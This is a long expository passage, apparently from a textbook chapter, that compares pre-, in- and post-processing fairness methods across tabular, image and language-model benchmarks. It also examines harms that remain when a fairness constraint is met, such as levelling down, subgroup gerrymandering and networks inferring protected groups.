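Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, use statistical tests to find which of these relationships have changed. In two medical applications, the real changes were more complicated than most methods assume, so a remedy designed for one kind of change may fail.

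*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when medical imaging networks move to new hospitals, using six chest X-ray datasets as well as skin and eye images. Corrections during training reduced the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the networks that were fairest there were often not the fairest elsewhere. Networks whose representations contained less information about demographic groups tended to have smaller gaps at new sites. This is a reason to consider that information when choosing a network, though having less of it does not guarantee smaller gaps.

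A lender can extend a fairness guarantee to a new population only by assuming a limit on how much that population differs from the old one. Suppose the probability of any event changes by at most $\tau_A$ within group A and at most $\tau_B$ within group B. Each group's approval rate then changes by no more than its group's limit, so a certified gap of $\varepsilon$ becomes at most $\varepsilon+\tau_A+\tau_B$. If the certified gap is 5 percentage points and both limits are 3 points, the new gap is at most 11 points. But the lender cannot reliably know these limits for a population it hasn't seen.

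Recalculating the correction on the new people, as the fairness layer does for average scores, avoids this assumption but requires knowing their group membership. The lender can instead keep measuring whether the constraint holds. It can check demographic parity once it has made enough decisions, but to check equal opportunity it has to wait until borrowers repay or default, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

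## How do the three families compare in experiments?

If one method leaves a 5-point gap at 29% error and another leaves a 2-point gap at 31%, it is unclear from those figures which is better. A fair comparison runs each method at many tolerances or penalty weights and compares the whole curves of error against gap. The methods also need the same base model, because a better classifier makes a fairness method look better regardless of its effect on fairness. They need equal tuning and repeated runs, since changing only the random seed can change the gap. They also need the same access to group data, since only some methods use each new applicant's group.

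Comparing methods at different tolerances can be misleading. In the loan example, the linear programme that corrects finished decisions raised the error rate from 26% to 34.1% when it enforced equalized odds exactly, but only to 30.6% when it allowed a gap of 5 points. A training method that leaves a 5-point gap at 32% error would therefore have a lower error rate than the exact correction, but a higher one than the correction with the same tolerance.

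### Thresholds on tabular data

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) reports a large comparison designed to avoid these mistakes. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models for 11 evaluations on six tabular datasets, five from the US census and one from a medical survey. The fairness criterion was equalized odds, usually across four racial groups.

The experiment covered 20 methods. Four were ordinary learners: logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Each of the other 16 combined one of these learners with one of two pre-processing methods or three in-processing methods, including both algorithms of Agarwal and colleagues. Each method was run with 50 random settings per dataset.

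To put the models on an equal footing, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" them by choosing new group thresholds for each model's scores that maximised accuracy with no fairness constraint. Suppose an ordinary network has 25% error and a 20-point gap, while a constrained one has 29% error and a 5-point gap. If unprocessing lowers the constrained network's error only to 27%, the ordinary network has the better scores. The ordinary network should then match or beat the constrained one once the lender sets its thresholds for a 5-point gap.

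Cruz and Hardt used validation data to pick the model with the highest accuracy before any adjustment, then set its threshold for each group at a range of allowed gaps between groups, one point apart. On separate test data, this one model matched or beat all 1,000 models trained on each dataset at every size of gap, within the 95% confidence intervals. The pre-processing methods had the worst trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. Among the remaining methods, Agarwal and colleagues' mixture method and FairGBM, a constrained version of gradient boosting, did best.

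Fairness methods may still be useful during training. In three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, and the thresholds then enforced fairness. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may explain some of the gain in accuracy, since the mixture method took about ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting.

Gradient boosting, not a neural network, also produced the best scores in all five census tasks. Cruz and Hardt think such scores are close to the true probabilities on tabular data, and Hardt and colleagues proved that correction is nearly optimal when they are. Cruz and Hardt did not see the failures that Woodworth and colleagues constructed, but they didn't test images or text. The result is also little help to a lender who isn't allowed to set thresholds by group.

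### When thresholds backfire

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested one threshold tool, ThresholdOptimizer, in eight evaluations, two of which used the same data, in areas such as criminal justice, lending, health and education. The base models were logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting. When the demographic parity gap started above 20 points, the tool reduced it in 9 of 14 cases. When it started below 5 points, the tool increased it in 3 of 4.

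Most of the failures with large gaps come from how the gap was measured. Narla compared the most and least favoured groups, however small they were, and the COMPAS test set had only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. With groups of fewer than 30 test records excluded, the gap shrank in 13 of the 14 cases.

The remaining failure occurred with a random forest that predicted students' results. The tool had set its thresholds on the training data, which the forest fitted perfectly, and the gap rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points. With thresholds set on held-out data, the gap fell to 0.7 points. The dataset has only 395 students, so these figures are noisy, but they are consistent with the earlier warning against choosing thresholds on training data.

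Models that were already nearly fair became only slightly less fair. Their gaps rose from 0.5 to 1.6 points, from 0.9 to 3.1 and from 1.8 to 1.9, so all three would still meet a 5-point tolerance. A gap of half a point also has very little room to shrink.

The tool also chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and repayers equal weight however few defaulters there are. In one consumer loan dataset, the share of borrowers whom gradient boosting predicted to default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% defaulted. Narla acknowledges that the study can't separate the effect of this objective from that of the fairness constraint. It still seems right to measure the gap first and to leave the model alone if the gap is already within the tolerance.

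### Language models as classifiers

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different ranking. It compares eight conventional methods with eight ways of prompting a language model, on six tasks from three tabular datasets. The results for the conventional methods are averages over four kinds of model, including a network with five hidden layers. In the table, the odds gap is the average of the gaps between men and women in true and false positive rates.

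| Method | Census accuracy | Census parity gap | Census odds gap | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS parity gap | COMPAS odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84.9% | 18.1 | 8.6 | 64.6% | 28.4 | 25.9 |
| Correlation tuning (pre-processing) | 84.5% | 13.3 | 3.7 | 65.1% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Adversarial training (in-processing) | 84.1% | 4.8 | 11.7 | 65.0% | 34.8 | 32.9 |
| Equalized odds correction (post-processing) | 82.6% | 10.5 | 2.6 | 60.9% | 4.0 | 2.8 |
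| Reject option (post-processing) | 77.6% | 3.6 | 11.8 | 64.7% | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 76.8% | 26.2 | 16.9 | 64.2% | 23.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, balanced examples | 78.0% | 15.6 | 8.0 | 64.0% | 1.5 | 2.8 |

Correlation tuning, which adjusts the training data to weaken its link with the group attribute, looks like the best compromise in this table, whereas pre-processing did worst in Cruz and Hardt's study. But the equalized odds correction, which changes finished decisions, aims for equal error rates, and the study behind the table gives one point per method instead of a curve. So the results don't show how the correction would do if allowed the same gap as correlation tuning. The reject option changes only decisions close to the threshold.

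The prompting methods turn each record into a sentence and give the language model 16 labelled examples. Averaged over the six tasks, the conventional methods had parity gaps 48% smaller and accuracy 11% higher than the prompting methods. Prompting also gave inconsistent results. With balanced examples, GPT-4o-mini had a parity gap on COMPAS of 1.5 points between men and women, but 55.1 points between racial groups.

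Li and colleagues repeated the census tasks with four stronger language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the conventional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Newer models have since replaced these, so the difference may have changed. Fine-tuning a language model on the full training set helped considerably, but the fine-tuned model was not significantly fairer than the conventional methods.

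Earlier studies of prompting reported better results, which Li and colleagues attribute to test sets with equal numbers of each combination of group and label. When they switched from such a set to a random sample, the average parity gap more than doubled. One reason is that half of each group is positive in a balanced test set, which removes the part of the parity gap caused by unequal base rates.

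Sampling noise probably explains some of the remaining difference. Both kinds of test set had 512 records, but a balanced one contains 128 high-earning women and a random one only about 19, which is too few to measure a true positive rate well. Chance differences then inflate the measured gap, so the random sample may exaggerate the unfairness that the balanced one hides.

Tabular foundation models are a closer match to this data. These networks are trained once on many tables, then make predictions for a new table by taking its labelled records as input, without changing any parameters. A lender using one has no training step in which to add a penalty or constraint, so it can only change the input records or correct the outputs. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compares three such networks under several pre-processing methods and finds that TabPFN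 generally gives the best trade-offs, but it does not rank the three families. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead moves the fairness objective into the original training, so the lender needs no further optimisation.

One small study of real lending data suggests that the choice of family can make little difference. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used 20,000 applications to a southern European lender. A neural network trained without correction approved a disadvantaged group at 0.58 times the rate of others. Reweighing raised this ratio to 0.85, and adversarial training raised it to 0.84. The study covers one lender and reports one result per method, so it is weak evidence for any ranking.

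### Images

Deep networks matter most for images and text, where gradient boosting on raw data is not competitive. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) ran 45,079 experiments on tabular, image and text data, but tested only in-processing methods. The best overall trade-off came from a penalty on HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence between predictions and group, though it did less well on images. For most methods, a larger penalty weight gave a smaller gap, but the results for adversarial training were scattered, with no clear pattern.

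FFB also checked whether the usual datasets have a gap to correct. On a census task of predicting who had moved house, ordinary training left a parity gap of only 0.1 points between two racial groups. Cruz and Hardt included the same task among their five census tasks, but they compared four groups, which can reveal larger differences.

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) trained over 7,000 networks to compare ordinary training with ten other methods on ten medical imaging datasets. No method was significantly better than ordinary training in overall AUC, the AUC of the worst-off group or the difference in AUC between groups. The same was true on test data from other sites.

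"Not significantly better" is weak evidence against a method here, because the test compares average ranks. With 11 methods and all 20 combinations of dataset and group attribute, two methods' average ranks would have to differ by about 3.4 places for the difference to be significant. SWAD, which averages the network's parameters over many training steps and does not use groups, ranked first for overall and worst-group AUC, so it may well offer a real but modest improvement.

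A more recent benchmark, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026), includes all three families. It used over 10,000 GPU hours on seven image datasets and tuned every method separately on each. The table shows results for four of the datasets, averaged over five runs. Each cell gives performance followed by the equalized odds gap in points. Performance is accuracy for the first two datasets and AUC for the two skin disease datasets.

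| Method | CelebA, wavy hair | Facet, visible face | HAM10000, malignant lesion | Fitzpatrick17k, malignant lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.6%, 18.1 | 67.6%, 3.5 | 88.4%, 13.2 | 89.7%, 5.1 |
| Random augmentation | 86.7%, 18.3 | 67.8%, 3.3 | 89.1%, 11.6 | 91.3%, 4.4 |
| Gap penalty | 85.6%, 6.1 | 67.0%, 1.1 | 85.0%, 1.9 | 89.6%, 4.5 |
| OxonFair (post-processing) | 86.5%, 21.9 | 68.1%, 16.6 | 88.5%, 0.7 | 89.6%, 0.7 |

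The penalty reduced the gap on all four datasets and lowered performance by between 0.1 and 3.4 points. Post-processing nearly eliminated the gap on the skin datasets but increased it on the other two. The increase may be due to how Tan and colleagues chose settings. They looked for settings that kept both groups' accuracy at least as high as under ordinary training, then chose the one with the smallest difference in accuracy, even if its equalized odds gap was large.

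The HAM10000 result also needs a check on the network's decisions, because OxonFair's demographic parity gap there was 0.7 points as well. If malignant lesions are more common in older patients, both gaps can be that small only if the network makes the same prediction for nearly everyone. This wouldn't show in the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

Tan and colleagues recommend training the network on randomly altered copies of the images (random augmentation) before trying any specialised fairness method. This improved average performance on all seven datasets. But the difference in performance between groups grew on five of them, because the group that already did better gained more. A lender or hospital that must keep this difference within a fixed limit would still need another method.

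They also tested large vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on the same questions without training them on the datasets. These models did not have consistently smaller gaps than the trained networks, and larger versions were not reliably fairer. The 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6 had higher average accuracy than the 7-billion-parameter version (70.8% versus 68.2%), but also a larger accuracy gap (7.3 points versus 3.9). None of these models had a fairness correction, so the results don't show which family of methods would work best on them.

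### Why the rankings disagree

The results disagree partly because the base models' scores vary in quality. Group thresholds can only use the information in those scores. Gradient boosting on a million census records leaves little for a fairness method to add, but an image network trained on 10,000 photographs may still have much to learn about the smaller group. In that case, better training can help more than any correction. Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser and of pretrained starting weights affected both accuracy and fairness, while batch size and depth mattered less.

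The choice of fairness criterion can determine a method's result in advance. Changing a group's threshold doesn't change the order of its scores, so it can't change the group's AUC. A benchmark that measures fairness by differences in AUC, as MEDFAIR mainly does, would therefore show no benefit from group-specific thresholds. In Li and colleagues' census results, adversarial training and the reject option do very well on demographic parity but worse than no correction on equalized odds.

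In Troxell and colleagues' fairness-layer experiments, training through a projection beat projecting afterwards. This seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt because the experiments constrained average scores and didn't test thresholds chosen to equalise decisions. The benchmark by Kliachkin and colleagues constrained average losses rather than scores or decisions.

The best method can also depend on the tolerance for unfairness. Suppose a lender uses the odds gap to choose among the methods in Li and colleagues' census results. If the lender accepts a gap of up to 5 points, correlation tuning qualifies, and its 84.5% accuracy is about 2 points higher than that of the equalized odds correction. If the limit is 3 points, the correction is the only method in the table that qualifies.

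Differences in tuning and data preparation can be larger than any of these effects. FFB found that reported accuracy on the same census dataset varied by up to 17 points between well-known fairness papers. In MEDFAIR, choosing between ordinary networks by their performance on their worst-off group, rather than by overall performance, significantly improved that group's AUC without a significant loss overall. If researchers select a fairness method's networks this way but not the baseline's, the method can appear to work even if its penalty or constraint does nothing.

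## What harm can remain when the constraint is met?

A group-fairness constraint limits the difference between two rates, but both rates can still be bad, and each is an average that can hide large differences within a group. A lender can therefore meet the constraint and still harm the people it was meant to protect.

### Closing the gap by serving people worse

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found a more extreme case in which both groups ended up worse off. They trained networks to recognise 13 attributes, such as eyeglasses or a smile, in celebrity photographs, and compared results for men and women. The table shows averages over these attributes. Each method has its own baseline because the network designs differed.

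| Training method | Gap in true positive rates | Better-served group | Worse-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1 | 12.5 points | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| Penalty on the gap | 3.8 points | 56.1% | 52.3% |
| Baseline 2 | 8.0 points | 80.9% | 72.9% |
| FairMixup | 3.6 points | 47.9% | 44.3% |
| Baseline 3 | 15.2 points | 72.3% | 57.1% |
| Weighting | 7.7 points | 67.4% | 59.7% |
| Separate outputs for each sex | 9.6 points | 75.6% | 66.1% |

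The penalty removed more than two-thirds of the gap, but the network then missed more true cases in both groups. A paper that reported only the gap and overall accuracy, which fell from 92.5% to 91.1%, would make this look like a small loss of accuracy in exchange for fairness. The last two methods did help the worse-served group, but their overall accuracy fell slightly, so part of the improvement may have come from predicting the attributes more often.

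Zietlow and colleagues attribute this harm to the networks' capacity to fit every training label, which means there are no real training errors for the penalty to shift from one group to the other. The penalty can still narrow the gap on new photographs by making the network worse, perhaps by adding noise to the gradients, because a network that guesses at random does equally badly on both groups.

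Levelling down also happens when the method works as intended. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, point out that any approval rate from 0% to 100% satisfies demographic parity if the groups share it, and that in practice the shared rate is chosen to maximise accuracy. That rate usually means fewer approvals for group A as well as more for group B, because refusing people who are only slightly more likely to repay than to default barely reduces accuracy.

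The equalized odds correction of the loan decisions is a severe case, since it took loans away from about 107 people in group A and gave loans to three or four in group B. The harm is easier to see in medicine. Suppose a screening system finds 80% of future cancers in white patients and 60% in Black patients, and flagging more borderline cases raises the rate for Black patients to 70%. Lowering the rate for white patients to 70% would close the remaining gap, but the system would miss more cancers in white patients and find no more in Black patients.

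Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that such losses need a justification that developers rarely give. They accept two reasons as possible justifications, but neither applies to missing cancers. Taking something from an advantaged group may be the only way to share a scarce resource, such as a college's sports budget. It can also be a temporary protest, as when Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing all marriage licences until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry.

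Evidence of levelling down also comes from a deployed system. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to bring the race and sex of the people who see a housing advert closer to those of the people eligible to see it. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, with Meta's system active for one of each pair. The racial difference was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. But with the system, the adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six tests with a hair-product advert, both groups saw less of it. The researchers had to estimate Meta's target from the system's own results, which makes the system look better, but the figures for reach don't depend on that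 estimate.

### Minimum levels instead of equal ones

A lender can avoid levelling down by setting a minimum approval rate for each group instead of a maximum gap between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this a minimum rate constraint. If the lender must approve at least 45% of each group, it has to raise group B's rate from 30%, and lowering group A's rate from 50% doesn't help it meet the requirement. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) instead suggests requiring both equality and that no group ends up worse off than it would be without any fairness rule.

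Floors reduce accuracy, usually by more than moving both groups to reach the same remaining gap. Raising only the disadvantaged group means the lender has to change decisions the network was more confident about, and the resulting errors include loans to people who will default. A floor on the true positive rate is also easy to meet badly, since approving everyone satisfies it. Somebody also has to choose the level, which Mittelstadt and colleagues regard as an advantage because it forces people to discuss how much harm is acceptable.

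Another option is to train for the worst-off group's accuracy. Zietlow and colleagues did this by repeatedly generating synthetic photographs for whichever group, defined by sex and label, was doing worst on held-out data. Averaged over 32 attributes, the worst group's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. But this objective doesn't limit the gap. With only two groups, men and women, and a smaller training set, the worst group's accuracy rose slightly while the gap grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points.

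When supply is fixed, enforcing equality between groups can also help the worst-off group, because whatever one group loses can go to another. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves this for equal opportunity under certain conditions, including equal base rates. If base rates differ, equal opportunity gives more to the group with the higher base rate. Suppose a funder has 50 grants for two groups of 100 people each, with 60 qualified people in the first group and 40 in the second, and can identify them perfectly. Equal opportunity gives 30 grants to the first group and 20 to the second, while maximising the smaller number of successful applicants gives 25 to each.

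### Gaps that appear only in combination

A lender can equalise approval rates by sex and by race and still treat one combination of the two very differently:

| Approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 50% |
| Black | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both constraints hold with zero tolerance, yet the lender refuses 80% of Black women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, call this fairness gerrymandering. The lender can't fix it by demanding parity for every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect network is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. They therefore specify a family of subgroups defined by protected attributes, and require for each subgroup $g$ that

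$$P(g)\times\big|P(D=1\mid g)-P(D=1)\big|\le\gamma.$$

The first factor is the subgroup's share of the population. For Black women, the left-hand side is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 points, which is within a limit of 5 points. A subgroup that makes up less than 5% of applicants could never exceed that limit, even if the lender refused all of its members. The limit therefore has to be far smaller than an ordinary tolerance.

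The weighting keeps the required sample size manageable. Ten yes-no attributes define 1,024 combinations. Under a standard bound, about 13,300 people are enough to estimate, for each combination, the share of all applicants who belong to it and are approved. With 95% confidence, all 1,024 estimates will be within 2 points of the true shares. Twenty attributes define over a million combinations but need only about 22,000 people. However, if 13,300 people are spread evenly over 1,024 combinations, each has about 13 people, far too few to measure the approval rate within that combination.

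Some subgroups are too small for any result to be conclusive, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates where this limit lies. Suppose a lender refuses half of all applicants. If it refuses all four members of a subgroup, a test at the 5% level finds nothing, because chance alone would produce that result 6% of the time. Five refusals out of five would count as evidence. With a standard correction for testing 1,024 subgroups, the minimum subgroup size rises to 15. In simulations in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a real gap of 15 points was detected in about 9% of runs with five people in the subgroup and 95% with 120. The paper recommends treating an undetected gap in a small subgroup as unresolved and looking at other evidence, such as which features the model uses.

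The other obstacle is the computation needed to find an unfair subgroup. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is essentially as hard as learning to predict the lender's decisions from protected attributes alone. For many natural families of subgroups, no efficient method is guaranteed to succeed on all data, but ordinary learning algorithms often do well in practice. Kearns and colleagues' training method is a version of the Lagrangian game in which an auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap and a learner retrains with extra penalties for that subgroup. The result is again a random mixture of models. In tests on four datasets, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) found that constraining single attributes left substantial subgroup unfairness, and that training with the auditor greatly reduced it with a mild loss of accuracy.

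### Networks that infer the group

A network trained with a fairness penalty doesn't need each new applicant's group as an input, but it may learn to infer the group. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, tested this on celebrity photographs. They trained networks to recognise one attribute while penalising the demographic parity gap for another, using 72 pairs of attributes and 12 penalty weights for each pair. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from each network's last layer. For 71 of the 72 pairs, a larger penalty tended to make the protected attribute easier to predict, and the trend was statistically significant for 62. For one pair, the classifier's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%. Relabelling the training data, as Kamiran and Calders proposed, had a similar effect.

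Being able to read the group from the last layer doesn't prove that the network uses it. The researchers therefore trained another network with two outputs, $f$ for the task and $g$ for the group, and looked for a weighted sum

$$F(x)=f(x)+a_1\,g(x)+a_2$$

that reproduced the penalised network's decisions. In their main example, which predicted whether a face was labelled attractive with sex as the protected attribute, this sum matched the decisions about as well as a second penalised network trained from a different random start. They then replaced each person's $g(x)$ with the typical value for the other sex. For the fairest networks, up to 30% of decisions changed, compared with about 7% from retraining alone.

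The optimal rule for demographic parity behaves the same way. When it can't use the group directly, it relies on each applicant's probability of belonging to group A, so two applicants who are equally likely to repay can get different decisions. More generally, Benítez-Peña and colleagues write that strict group parity often requires treating similar people differently.

The swap changes an approximation of the network rather than the network itself, and when the penalty had barely reduced the gap, too few decisions changed for the test to show anything. Lohaus and colleagues didn't test adversarial training, which tries to remove group information, and don't expect it to give the same result. Despite these limits, a lender can't claim that its network ignores race or sex just because the network never receives them as inputs, and this weakens the legal case for preferring constrained training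 to group thresholds.

### When the labels record past discrimination

Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare decisions with recorded labels. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people who are qualified for a job and 100 who are not. Past managers recorded 90 of the qualified people in group A as successful, 60 of those in group B, and no unqualified people in either group. A network that reproduces these records without error satisfies equalized odds, yet it selects 90% of the qualified people in group A and 60% in group B. A network that selected every qualified person and nobody else would violate equalized odds, because its false positive rates, measured against the records, would be 10/110, or 9%, in group A and 40/140, or 29%, in group B.

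Crime data has the same problem, since police record arrests, not crimes, and a group they watch more closely will have more arrests. Nobody can correct the error rates without knowing how the records are biased. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend demographic parity where past data is likely to be prejudiced and there is no agreed truth, as in hiring, and equal opportunity where the truth is clear and missed cases do most of the harm, as in cancer screening. Demographic parity would equalise selection rates in the hiring example, but the network would still rank people within group B by what it learned from the biased records.

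### Harm that the measurement leaves out

A constraint can cover only groups that somebody has thought of and recorded. Disability varies widely, people may describe their ethnicity differently on different forms, and many prefer not to disclose their sexual orientation. A lender that sorts people into fixed categories can miss discrimination that doesn't match those categories.

The network is also often only one part of the decision. Green and Chen showed people an algorithm's risk assessments of defendants and asked them to make pretrial rulings. On average, the participants rated Black defendants as riskier than the algorithm did and white defendants as less risky, so equal scores would not have produced equal rulings.

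An organisation can also choose a measure that suits it. The measure in Meta's settlement is how often an advert appears, not how many people see it, so showing it once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. The settlement also allows 19% of larger housing adverts to exceed the 10% limit on racial differences. Using data on political adverts, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19% would leave out about 79% of all views. The terms permit Meta to do this, but the researchers don't show that it does.

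### Is a partial constraint still worth having?

If the lender drops the constraint, the biased records, the unrecorded groups and the people who overrule the network all remain, and so does the gap that the lender could have limited. Meta's system did reduce the share of Black viewers for the hair-product advert, from 60–65% to about 43–44%, close to the estimated target. The loss of reach was also avoidable. When Imana and colleagues split an advert's budget between groups instead, the advert reached more people in every group than under Meta's system, at a lower cost.

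Levelling down is also easy to detect if the lender reports each group's rates as well as the difference between them. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that parity measures are useful as a warning, and object mainly to using them to choose models. They note that when a method works as intended, at least one disadvantaged group is better off. The equal opportunity correction in the loan example helped group B's repayers without taking any loans from group A. A lender can compare the constrained and unconstrained networks' results for each group on new data, and reject the constrained network if it serves both groups worse, as the one trained with FairMixup did.
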